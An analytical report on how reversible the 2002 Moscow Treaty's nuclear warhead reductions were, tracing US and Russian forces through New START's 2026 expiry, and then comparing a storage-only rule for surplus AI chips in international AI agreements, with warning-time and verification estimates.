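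On his reading, Article IV ended the treaty before the deadline, so Article I required nothing. It is hard to believe that two governments negotiated for months over a number they meant to have no effect. Powell's reading, under which each country had to be at or below 2,200 on 31 December, is much more natural. But Powell also explained that the word "limit" in Article I would matter only if the two countries extended the treaty. Without an extension, each would have been free to start reloading the next day. Powell expected that they would want to extend it and told the committee not to focus so much on one day.

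Paine also described how a country could exploit the American definition, which left out warheads on systems in overhaul. Shortly before the deadline, it could announce that enough of its force had gone into overhaul to meet the limit, then return those systems to service. He admitted that he did not expect this soon, for the political and financial reasons Powell and Rumsfeld had given. It would also have been hard to do on a large scale. A Trident submarine carries 192 warheads when each missile has eight. To hide 1,600 warheads, the Navy would have had to declare nine of its fourteen submarines in overhaul at once, which would not have been credible. It could have hidden one or two hundred this way, so the definition had a real but small flaw.

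The withdrawal clause made the limit even easier to escape. Feingold objected to the three months' notice and to the freedom to leave without giving a reason. Powell told him that three months was a compromise and that two or six might also have been acceptable. He added in writing that the shorter period would let each country respond in time to a fault in its warheads or a new threat. He also said that dropping the need for a reason made little legal difference, because under the older wording each country judged for itself whether its supreme interests were in danger.

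The record supports Powell on that last point. The ABM Treaty required a country to give a reason and six months' notice before leaving. The United States had just left it over Russia's objection, and having to give a reason had neither prevented nor delayed this. The Moscow Treaty's shorter notice period mattered more. A country could have redeployed between 200 and 800 warheads in three months. In six months it might have redeployed twice as many, or the other country might have persuaded it to stay in the treaty.

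The committee pointed out that a country could give notice on 30 September 2012 and leave the treaty before the limit applied. Powell answered that this was not plausible, because both countries had announced their cuts and would begin them long before the deadline. This was a prediction, and the treaty did not oblige either government to act that way. Powell also told Feingold that a president could withdraw without the Senate's approval, although he later wrote that the administration intended to discuss any withdrawal with Congress first.

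Until the end of 2012, either country could redeploy stored warheads without using the withdrawal clause, as long as it returned to the treaty limit by that deadline. The clause mattered to a government that wanted more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the final day, or a larger force if the two countries extended the treaty.

### Why Russia had less freedom to reverse

The treaty allowed both countries to put warheads back on missiles, but Russia had less capacity to do so. Powell told the committee that Russia was already retiring its SS-24s, ten-warhead missiles carried on trains, because of their age and for safety reasons. He expected most of the SS-18s and SS-19s to reach the end of their service lives and be retired by 2012. The United States kept a Trident missile after taking four warheads off it, but when Russia scrapped an SS-18, it no longer had a missile to carry the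 ten warheads it had stored.

Russia could not easily pay to maintain its old missiles. Biden put its yearly defence budget at about $7.5 billion, against roughly $390 billion for the United States, and said the comparison would hardly change if his figure were off by a factor of three. Lugar thought Russia could not even meet its treaty obligations without American help to dismantle its weapons.

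Rumsfeld argued that Russia had the advantage, with working production lines for both warheads and missiles. In the time it would take the United States to redeploy its stored warheads, he said, Russia "could easily produce a larger number of new ones." To do so, Russia would have had to build more than 2,400 warheads in three years, or over 800 a year, and faster still if the United States redeployed its warheads sooner. Rumsfeld had no evidence that it could, and later in the same hearing he told Lugar that the United States did not know how many weapons Russia could produce in a year. Russia would also have needed missiles for the new warheads, and it was running out of missiles.

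Rumsfeld's argument was stronger over a longer period. The American reserve was limited, and once it ran out the United States would have had to wait years for new warheads, while Russia could have kept building them. The Moscow Treaty also let Russia put several warheads on each new land-based missile, which START II would have banned, so a richer Russia could have rebuilt its force fairly cheaply. This would have taken many years, and satellites and START inspectors could have seen the new launchers. Returning American reserve warheads to service would have been faster and harder for the other side to monitor.

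Powell told Biden that the Russians had a good idea of how many warheads the United States could put back and had still agreed to go down to the same level. But Russia's agreement does not show that it was content with the arrangement. Bush had made clear that he would cut to 2,200 and keep the reserve with or without a treaty, so Russia would have given up a legal limit and gained nothing on stored warheads by refusing to sign.

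Powell also thought that "break-out", a sudden return above the limit, no longer mattered much between countries that were not enemies. But when Feingold asked what might lead the administration to redeploy stored warheads, Rumsfeld gave three reasons: a fault in the deployed ones, an unexpected change in world affairs, and another country's attempt to "sprint toward parity or superiority". Paine pointed out that the last reason contradicted Powell's assurance that Bush would feel safe with 2,200 warheads even if Russia kept 6,000. If the United States wanted a reserve against a Russian build-up, Russian planners had just as much reason to worry about an American one. Biden said other countries would consider the number of warheads the United States could return to when deciding what they needed.

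### What "fully" overstates

Powell put the American force in 2002 at around 6,000 warheads, so reaching 2,200 meant cutting about 3,800. About 1,100 of these (29 per cent) belonged to the Peacekeepers and the four submarines and would have been very hard to bring back. The planned reserve of 2,400 equals 63 per cent of the cut. The United States could probably have undone a larger share of the real reduction, because the starting figure is a START count, which overstates how many warheads were actually on missiles.

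The American reductions were therefore largely, but not fully, reversible. Russia's were much less so, because it was losing the launchers it would have needed. The United States could have reversed most of its reduction within one to three years, at modest cost and without breaking the Moscow Treaty, provided that Congress paid for the work and the force was back down to 2,200 warheads on the last day of 2012.

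## What the two countries did with their warheads after 2003

Neither the United States nor Russia rebuilt its deployed force while the Moscow Treaty was in effect. The American count fell in every report the State Department published and was below 2,200 more than three and a half years before the deadline. The whole American stockpile, which includes stored warheads, shrank by even more. But the government retired warheads about twice as fast as it took them apart, so thousands of retired warheads were still intact, awaiting dismantlement. Russia published no count of its deployed warheads until 2011, so its record before then rests on estimates.

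### The American count

The Senate had required the president to report every year on progress towards the limit. The early public reports gave no exact warhead count. The State Department first published an exact count in October 2006, reporting that the United States had 3,878 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2005, according to Boese's *U.S. Reports on Nuclear Treaty Implementation*.

| Date | Deployed American strategic warheads |
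|---|---|
| 2001 | more than 6,000 |
| 31 December 2005 | 3,878 |
| 31 December 2006 | 3,696 |
| 30 September 2007 | 3,079 |
| 31 December 2007 | 2,871 |
| 5 February 2009 | 2,203 |
| May 2009 | 2,126 |
| 31 December 2009 | 1,968 |

The figures for 2001 and September 2007 come from *U.S. Article VI Accomplishments*, a U.S. government brochure on American disarmament. *World nuclear forces, 2008* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen 2008) quotes the State Department's figure for the end of 2006, and *START Anew* (Kimball 2008) gives the figure for the end of 2007. Kristensen published the three figures for 2009, two of them from State Department fact sheets.

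The 2001 figure is probably too high. Kristensen (2010), in *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit*, calculated that the United States had removed about 3,436 warheads from missiles and bomber bases since signing the treaty. Adding the 1,968 that remained gives a force of about 5,400 at signing.

The Pentagon had planned to reach 3,500 to 4,000 warheads by 2007 but was already in that range at the end of 2005. By then the Air Force had retired the Peacekeepers and the Navy had taken four Trident submarines out of nuclear service. The count fell by only 182 in 2006 and then by 825 in 2007.

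The treaty's count fell most in 2007, and most of that drop probably came from bombers. Kile and colleagues estimated that the land-based missiles lost 136 warheads that year and that the Trident missiles still carried about six each at the end of the year. Meanwhile, the Air Force retired its advanced cruise missiles and withdrew about half of its older air-launched ones under a separate order from Bush to shrink the whole stockpile, so the treaty seems to have had little to do with the drop.

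The Navy planned to cut the warheads on each Trident missile from six to four, which would remove 576 warheads from the 288 missiles in the American count. That probably explains most of the 668-warhead drop in the count between the end of 2007 and 5 February 2009. Kristensen reported that month that the United States had met the limit of 2,200, although the exact count of 2,203 was still three warheads over. By May the count was clearly under the limit. The Pentagon had first aimed to meet the limit in 2012, and then in 2010.

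The cuts continued below the treaty's limit. At the end of 2009 the United States had fewer than 2,000 deployed strategic warheads for the first time since 1956.

### How firm the Russian figures are

Russia regularly reported its START I totals, which are reliable but are calculated as if every missile carried the number of warheads the treaty attributed to it. Outside analysts tried to estimate how many warheads Russia had actually deployed.

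| Date | Outside estimate of deployed strategic warheads | Russia's START I total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 3,352 | |
| July 2006 | | 4,384 |
| January 2007 | 3,284 | |
| January 2008 | 3,113 | 4,147 |
| January–February 2009 | about 2,700 | 3,909 |
| January 2010 | about 2,600 | |

The 2006 and 2007 estimates come from *World nuclear forces, 2006* (2006) and *World nuclear forces, 2007* (2007), both by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Kile and colleagues wrote SIPRI's 2008 chapter. The 2009 estimate is Kristensen's, and NTI reports the 2010 estimate. Kristensen worked on the SIPRI estimates as well as his own for the Federation of American Scientists, so agreement between the two sets is not independent confirmation.

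The method behind the Russian estimates can be checked against the United States, which published an official number. SIPRI estimated the American force at 5,021 warheads in January 2006, when the State Department counted 3,878. Its estimates for the next two years were 4,545 against an official 3,696 and 3,575 against 2,871, so it was 23 to 30 per cent too high each time. Some of the gap may come from bomber weapons, which Kile and colleagues put at 1,083 in 2008 and Kimball at only about 500. Analysts missed by 700 or more in a country that publishes budgets and holds hearings, so the Russian figures could easily be wrong by several hundred, though the downward trend is more reliable than any single number.

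New START produced the first agreed count of Russia's force. On 5 February 2011 Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads and the United States 1,800, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*.

Russia's warhead count fell by about a thousand in a year largely because the counting rule changed. New START counts each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons are stored at its base. In 2010 the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated Russia's force at 2,504 warheads under the American rule for the Moscow Treaty and 1,741 under New START's, a difference of 763. Adding that difference to the official count of 1,537 gives 2,300, which would put Russia roughly a hundred warheads above the Moscow Treaty's limit, with almost two years left to remove them.

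Russia was also retiring its SS-18s and SS-19s more slowly than Powell had led senators to expect. Between January 2008 and July 2009, the number of SS-18s stayed at 104 and the number of SS-19s fell from 122 to 120.

### Where the American warheads went

The size of the American stockpile was secret until May 2010, when the Obama administration published it in the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The document sorts warheads by condition:

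- An active warhead is ready to use or could soon be. It has its bottle of tritium, a radioactive gas that decays and needs regular replacement.
- An inactive warhead sits at a depot without its tritium bottle.
- A retired warhead no longer works and is waiting for dismantlement.

The stockpile consists of the active and inactive warheads. Retired ones drop out of the total even though they are intact.

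| Year to 30 September | Stockpile at end of year | Fall during the year | Warheads dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10,457 | | |
| 2003 | 10,027 | 430 | 222 |
| 2004 | 8,570 | 1,457 | 206 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 210 | 280 |
| 2006 | 7,853 | 507 | 253 |
| 2007 | 5,709 | 2,144 | 545 |
| 2008 | 5,273 | 436 | 648 |
| 2009 | 5,113 | 160 | 356 |
| Total | | 5,344 | 2,510 |

The United States was building almost no new warheads, so the difference between the last two columns is roughly the number added to the queue, about 2,800 over the seven years. Kristensen estimated the whole queue at 4,200 in February 2009, and the official description was "several thousand".

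Two-thirds of the fall in the stockpile came in two years, and the cuts in both reflect Bush's order. A dispute between the Pentagon and the Energy Department over how large a reserve to keep had delayed the stockpile plan, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Still SORTing Out Nuclear Reductions* reported in 2004. In May of that year, Bush approved a plan to cut the total stockpile, deployed and stored, by nearly half from its 2001 level by 2012. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2008), by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, describes this order as "in addition to" the Moscow Treaty. The agency announced that the government had met the goal five years early and that Bush had ordered a further cut of almost 15 per cent.

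Kile and colleagues thought the 2007 cut had happened "largely on paper". The Defense Department had transferred ownership of the warheads to the Energy Department, which had nowhere to put them, so most would stay at their bases for several years. They were right about where the warheads were, but the transfer still mattered because the Pentagon had stopped planning to use them and nobody was going to maintain them. A retired warhead would need work before it could go back on a missile, so it is harder to return to service than a reserve warhead but much easier than a dismantled one.

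The dismantlement figures are weaker evidence of disarmament than they look. The plant near Amarillo took apart about 360 warheads a year between 2003 and 2009, compared with more than a thousand a year in the mid-1990s. By 2007 the plant was prioritizing work to extend the lives of warheads the Pentagon meant to keep, and the government did not expect to finish dismantling the warheads already in the queue until 2023.

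Some of the work also dealt with much older cuts. The plant finished dismantling two types in those years, the W79 artillery shell and the W56 warhead of the Minuteman II, both of which the United States had given up in the 1990s. A warhead that the Navy took off a Trident missile in 2008 would have been far back in the queue, if it was in the queue at all. Dismantlement also did not get rid of the plutonium, and the plant had about 15,000 plutonium cores in storage in January 2008.

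The US administration advertised a 146 per cent rise in warhead dismantlements in 2007. Kile and colleagues estimated from older data that this meant about 260 warheads. The declassified figure was 545, more than double their estimate, so secrecy had made the government's record look worse than it was. The actual rise over the previous year, however, was 115 per cent.

Subtracting the 1,968 deployed strategic warheads and about 500 tactical ones from the US stockpile of 5,113 leaves roughly 2,650 in storage. This is close to the 2,400 that the Pentagon said in 2002 it would keep ready for return to deployment, plus some spares and older tactical bombs. SIPRI had put the reserve at about 3,000 in January 2004, so it did not grow as warheads came off the missiles.

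The Pentagon kept thousands of usable warheads, as critics had predicted. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration acknowledged this in a letter to Congress, *Administration Plans Significant Reduction In Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2004), and argued that reserves "take on even greater importance" as the deployed force shrinks. But any critics who expected every removed warhead to go into reserve were wrong. The United States retired more warheads than it removed from deployment, though no treaty required it to retire any.

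### Russia's stored warheads

Russia published neither the size of its stockpile nor the number of warheads it dismantled. SIPRI estimated that Russia had about 15,000 warheads of all kinds in January 2007, of which some 9,300 were in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Its estimates for a year later were 14,000 and 8,800. Neither year's estimates separate usable reserve warheads from those awaiting dismantlement, the distinction that matters most for judging how far Russia could reverse its reductions.

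The best physical evidence that Russia was taking warheads apart is the uranium it sold. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, and American power stations burned it as fuel. By about 2008 the total had passed 325 tonnes, which an American government brochure converts into nearly 13,000 weapons at 25 kilograms each. This conventional conversion is not a count of warheads and does not distinguish strategic weapons from tactical ones. Still, Russia could not put that uranium back into a warhead. The agreement predated the Moscow Treaty by nine years, and Russia was paid for the uranium.

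### How much the treaty caused

Powell told Biden in July 2002 that Bush would have made the cuts whatever Russia did. Powell was defending a treaty without inspections, so he had a motive to say that Russia's behaviour did not matter, but the record supports his claim. Bush had announced the numbers before the talks began. The Peacekeeper and Trident retirements, which made up much of the early cut, dated back to plans for START II, and SIPRI noted in 2004 that the treaty required nothing beyond earlier arms control initiatives. The United States then went below the treaty's limit early, kept cutting, and retired thousands of stored warheads that the treaty did not mention.

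A treaty can matter by stopping a government from changing its mind, which is harder to see in the figures. The Navy took warheads off its Trident missiles to get under a ceiling of 2,200, the limit set by both Bush and the treaty. No later president wanted to stop at 3,000, but the treaty would have prohibited that only on 31 December 2012, the day the limit was due to apply and the treaty was due to expire.

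Russia's deployed warheads would probably have declined without the treaty. Woolf calculated that Russia would have 2,064 deployed warheads after a decade if it built 30 land-based missiles a year with three warheads each, and 1,624 if it built ten a year with one warhead each. Russia had been adding fewer than ten missiles a year. Both totals are below the treaty's limit of 2,200, so the limit would have constrained Russia only if it had built missiles much faster than it could then afford.

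The treaty's clearest effect was that the United States published yearly counts of its warheads. The State Department released them because the Senate had attached a reporting requirement to the treaty. Without those counts, this report would have only estimates for the American side, and those were about a quarter too high.

### What New START changed

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, gave each country seven years to come down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this last limit was meant to prevent the countries from quickly exceeding the other two.

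The State Department described the new warhead limit as 30 per cent below the Moscow Treaty's. For the United States, 440 of the 650 warheads between the two limits came from a change in the rule for counting bomber warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists had counted the same American force as 2,202 warheads under the old rule and 1,762 under the new one.

The inspections were a much bigger improvement. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and declared how many warheads were on their missiles. Inspectors at a missile or submarine base could pick a missile, and the host then had to show them its front end with a separate cover over each warhead, so they could count the warheads without seeing their design. This solved a problem from START I, when a Navy shield had kept Russian inspectors from counting the warheads on a Trident missile.

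New START also limited launchers, though the United States left these reductions until late. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, the Navy closed four launch tubes on each of its fourteen Trident submarines, 56 in all, starting after September 2016. *New START Data* (Kristensen 2017) found the United States within every limit, with 1,393 deployed warheads on 660 deployed launchers.

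Like the Moscow Treaty, New START set no limit on stored warheads and did not require either country to dismantle any. In 2014 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had 4,650 warheads in its stockpile and 2,700 awaiting dismantlement. The United States was reducing that backlog although no treaty required it. The Federation estimated that Russia had 4,300 warheads in its stockpile and 3,500 awaiting dismantlement, a total of 7,800, compared with SIPRI's figure of 14,000 for 2008. Dismantlement must explain some of the difference, but the analysts may also have changed their assumptions.

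New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States voluntarily announced that it had 1,419 deployed warheads on 1 March 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Russia had declared 1,474 a year earlier.

In this record, the closest either country came to going back above a limit was in 2024. The State Department reported with high confidence that Russia did nothing large-scale beyond New START's limits that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. But it thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Without inspections, American officials could not determine whether it had.

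### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits either country's strategic warheads. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but did not accept the offer before the deadline. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. There is no public evidence that either country has since put stored warheads back on its missiles. In June the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of New START, wrote that the United States had kept to the limits until they expired and that "this appears to be continuing". On 28 October *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the Trump administration "would be right to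 upload", which suggests that it had not announced that it was doing so. There is less evidence on Russia, because it no longer shares data and American inspectors have no access.

Both countries could still deploy more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 bomber weapons available, hundreds of them already at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to U.S. submarines would take many months. Fully loading the U.S. land-based missiles and refilling fifty empty silos could raise the number of warheads on those missiles from 400 to 800, though refilling the silos would probably take several years. Russia could add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly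 double.

Even the launcher cuts may be reversible. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the closed launch tubes on the Trident submarines, which could begin after 1 March 2026. The Federation expected the work to meet significant internal opposition and take at least several months.

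## How a storage-only rule for AI chips compares with the 2002 treaty

Many proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on controlling the specialised chips that AI needs. If an agreement left a country with more chips than it could use, its government would have to decide whether to destroy or keep them, as the Pentagon did with the warheads it removed after 2002. A storage-only rule would require each country to take its surplus chips out of use and store them but, like the Moscow Treaty, would not require it to destroy any.

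### What AI chips are and why a country might have too many

AI chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train a model, running calculations on thousands of chips for weeks or months to set the numbers inside it. They also use the chips to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The chips sit in racks in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between them. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip.

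People who want to limit AI focus on chips for much the same reason that START I's negotiators focused on silos. Both are easier to find and count than anything else involved. Few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

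An agreement could create surplus chips in several ways. It could cap the number of chips in use, or ban large training runs and leave the chips bought for them with no permitted use. Other chips might become surplus because inspectors couldn't tell what they were being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some chips may have such weak security features that their owners would need to replace the chips before anyone could trust data from them.

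### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 ask for

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps). Each country would have to put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility declared to an international technical body. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models while inspectors watched, so the draft would mainly regulate how chips are used.

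Under Article V of the draft, surplus, broken and decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight or resell its parts without permission. Owners do not have to destroy surplus chips, but they have no other way to remove them from the count. START I treated empty silos the same way.

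Article VII of the draft comes closest to monitored storage. If the technical body cannot rule out that some chips are doing banned work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar last resort, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on a complete shutdown if other forms of monitoring fail. In all three cases the chips could stay in their data centres, and the purpose is to deal with doubt about their use.

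Other proposals would keep chips in use. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing, including security features inside the chips, devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends devices that could verify or enforce rules on how chips are used. For older chips without such devices, it suggests a census based on the makers' records, followed by a register, random inspections and a recall of some chips to add the devices.

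The blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips altogether, along with the factories that make them. Companies would be bought out, and people who handed in unaccounted-for chips would be paid. Scher and colleagues considered a milder version, in which countries would stop production or destroy existing chips. They accepted that this would lengthen breakout time, because a country would first have to rebuild its capacity to make chips, but doubted that the gain was worth losing every AI service the chips could run.

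*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan keeps AI chips working under observation and gives each country the means to destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.

None of these proposals includes a storage-only rule. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories, none of which is storage or destruction of surplus chips. A storage-only rule is therefore hypothetical, and the talks that might lead to one have barely begun. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander described a proposed dialogue between the two governments and urged them to limit it to a modest exchange of technical practices, well short of an arms control agreement.

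### The two rules side by side

A storage-only rule could take two forms. Under unwatched storage, each government would keep its surplus chips wherever it liked and nobody else would check them. Under monitored storage, the other party or an international body would watch the chips through seals, cameras, counts or inspections.

| | Moscow Treaty | Unwatched chip storage | Monitored chip storage |
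|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule caps | Deployed strategic warheads, on one day | Chips in use | Chips in use |
| What the owner must destroy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who watches the store | Only the owner | Only the owner | The other party or an international body |
| What a stored item needs to work again | A place on a missile or bomber | A rack, power, cooling and networking | The same, and a way past the seals and cameras |
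| Civilian value of a stored item | Almost none | High | High |
| Who can make replacements | Russia at once, the United States after most of a decade | Both, but American firms far faster | Both, unless the rule also caps production |

Storing AI chips without monitoring is close to the Moscow Treaty's approach. Monitored storage goes well beyond the treaty and is more like the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

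A cap on AI chips in use would have to define "in use", whereas Article I of the Moscow Treaty did not define which warheads counted. The United States left out warheads for submarines in overhaul, and a similar rule for chips would let a company leave out any it had switched off for repair. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting broken chips as working ones. Their draft would also cover chips in a warehouse, because it counts chips kept in the same place as a single group even if no cable connects them.

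Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Missed chips matter more as the cap on chips in use gets lower. Suppose a country has a million chips and may use 100,000, but the other side has missed 50,000. The missed chips are only 5 per cent of the stock, but they would let the country run 50 per cent more chips than the rule allows. Destroying the declared surplus instead of storing it would not solve this problem.

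A working data centre is hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite pictures. They warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that smaller sites are much harder to identify. Unplugged chips draw no power and need no cooling, so satellites would have almost nothing to detect at a warehouse full of them. Inspectors would therefore need to register chips before anyone unplugged them.

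Warheads, like chips, are hard to see, but START I's negotiators could count silos instead. A rule for chips could count the places for them in data centres, but those places have other uses, and a company could build more without breaking the rule.

Checking that chips are switched off should be easier than checking how someone uses them. Baker and colleagues want to protect the models, data and code on chips in use from theft by inspectors, and list unsolved technical problems. Inspectors at a warehouse would not need to see any models, data or code. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification suggests that inspectors might visit data centres under an arrangement like START's to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They could do the same at a warehouse. The main difficulty would be showing that a sealed crate held working chips and not broken or fake ones. Inspectors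 could test this by opening a sample of crates and checking serial numbers.

How quickly a country could use its chips again depends on how it took them out of service. Chips switched off in their racks are the easiest to bring back, since the power, cooling and cables are still there. They resemble Biden's example of an SS-18 that its crew had disabled with the warheads still on top. Chips moved to a warehouse would have to be transported and reinstalled, as stored warheads would. Removing the racks and power equipment as well would be more like eliminating a launcher.

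Scher and colleagues also describe a way to limit chips that stay in use. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables could leave chips able to run a model but not to train a large one. This resembles the smaller warhead platforms that Powell rejected as costly and restrictive, and owners of AI chips could raise the same objections.

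In 2002 the American government argued for storing warheads partly because Russia could make new ones and the United States could not. With AI chips, the United States has the production advantage over China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported public estimates that American firms would produce at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least fifty times as many in 2026. If both countries destroyed 100,000 equally powerful chips, the United States could replace its own much sooner, so China would have the stronger reason to insist on storage. The American advantage depends partly on factories in Taiwan, however, and would shrink if they stopped supplying American firms.

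A cap on chips in use would also do little to limit future capacity if each country could keep adding to its store. The Moscow Treaty had the same weakness. Scher and colleagues propose letting the coalition limit yearly chip production, while allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. They say the limit is meant to prevent a stockpile that would speed up breakout.

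### How much warning a store would give

The warning a country gets is the time its partner needs to reinstall the stored chips, minus the time the country takes to notice. Suppose the partner has 100,000 chips in storage and can reinstall 2,000 a day. Reinstalling them all would take 50 days.

If inspectors visited every 30 days, the country could start reinstalling chips just after a visit. By the next one it would have reinstalled 60,000, and the partner would have 20 days' warning before the rest were back in use. If an electronic seal signaled the first opened crate within a day, the partner would have 49 days' warning. Scher and colleagues propose that each country update its list of chips at least every 90 days. If the partner had only that list, all the chips could be back in use before the next update.

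The partner may care less about the whole store than about a single banned training run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 would take 11,691 days to perform the 10^24 operations at which their ban begins. If the country puts each day's 2,000 chips to work the following day, they will have done 12,000 chip-days of work by the end of the fourth day, just over the limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations. The same chips would reach that limit on about day 142, more than three months after the last one was back in its rack.

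| What the partner wants to stop | When it would happen | Warning from a seal that reports within a day | Warning from checks every 30 days | Warning from a 90-day register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10^24 operations | Day 4 | 3 days | None | None |
| The return of all 100,000 chips | Day 50 | 49 days | 20 days | None |
| A training run of 10^27 operations | Day 142 | 141 days | 112 days | 52 days |

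The table gives the worst case for each kind of check. It assumes the country can keep adding chips to a training run without losing time, which would be hard in practice. It also assumes the country installs only 2,000 chips a day. At 5,000 a day, the whole store would be back in use in 20 days, so monthly inspections might give no warning, while the seal would still give 19 days.

The partner also needs time to act. Under Scher and colleagues' dispute procedure, a country accused of cheating has up to five days to explain itself. It must then admit inspectors within 24 hours if the coalition's leading members call for a special inspection. These steps would take about six days of the 20-day period and all of the three-day one.

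Taking out the racks and power equipment would lengthen the warning, as eliminating launchers did under START I. If a country needed 180 days to rebuild them and then 50 to reinstall the chips, a partner that spotted the building work within 30 days would have at least 200 days' warning. Unlike a new missile silo, however, an empty data centre may have an innocent explanation. A company could build one for ordinary computing and the government could later fill it with stored chips, which would cut the partner's warning back to 20 or 49 days.

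Rules about moving chips could help by making the first step toward using them again a violation. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moved AI chips. A seal broken without notice would then be evidence of cheating, even if the country had not yet switched on any chips. The Moscow Treaty, by contrast, did not prohibit returning warheads to missiles before the deadline.

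### The case for storage

The strongest argument for storage is that governments might accept it. In 2002 the United States refused to eliminate launchers but accepted a treaty that left its reserve warheads alone. Governments that expect AI to bring them wealth and military power may be just as reluctant to destroy chips. They may also find storage easier to accept than a plan that makes their working data centres vulnerable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan would let the United States and China cripple each other's economies, and that either might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Storing surplus chips in a warehouse would give each country much less leverage over the other, since no business would depend on those chips from day to day.

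Storage also preserves useful hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost roughly $3.1 billion. Owners could use their chips again if the agreement ended or if inspectors found a reliable way to check how people used them. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so they would lose more of their value the longer they stayed in storage.

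The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because companies own most of these chips, whereas the Pentagon was storing its own warheads. A company that has to store its chips loses the income from them and may demand compensation, just as it would if the government had destroyed them. Scher and colleagues expect that some governments would buy chips outright, and note that the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use.

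Stored chips could also be insurance against cheating. If one country found that the other had a secret data centre, it could put its own chips back into use instead of starting from nothing. Rumsfeld justified the American warhead reserve in much the same way.

The value of this insurance depends on why the countries made the agreement. If each is mainly afraid of falling behind the other, a store of chips protects both. If they agree with Scher and colleagues that anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone, answering a secret project with a second one would increase the danger. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries would respond to cheating with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack on the cheater's chips. A country with that policy would need reliable warning of cheating far more than its own reserve of chips.

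### The case against storage

The main objection to a storage-only rule is that it leaves too little time to stop a country that changes its mind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their existing chips and the factories that make them, a government might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. With the chips in storage, as in the example above, it would take 50 days. If the chips were destroyed but the factories stayed open, the time would fall somewhere in between, and would be short for a country with good access to new chips. Part of the objection to storage is therefore an objection to leaving the factories open, and it applies to destroying chips too.

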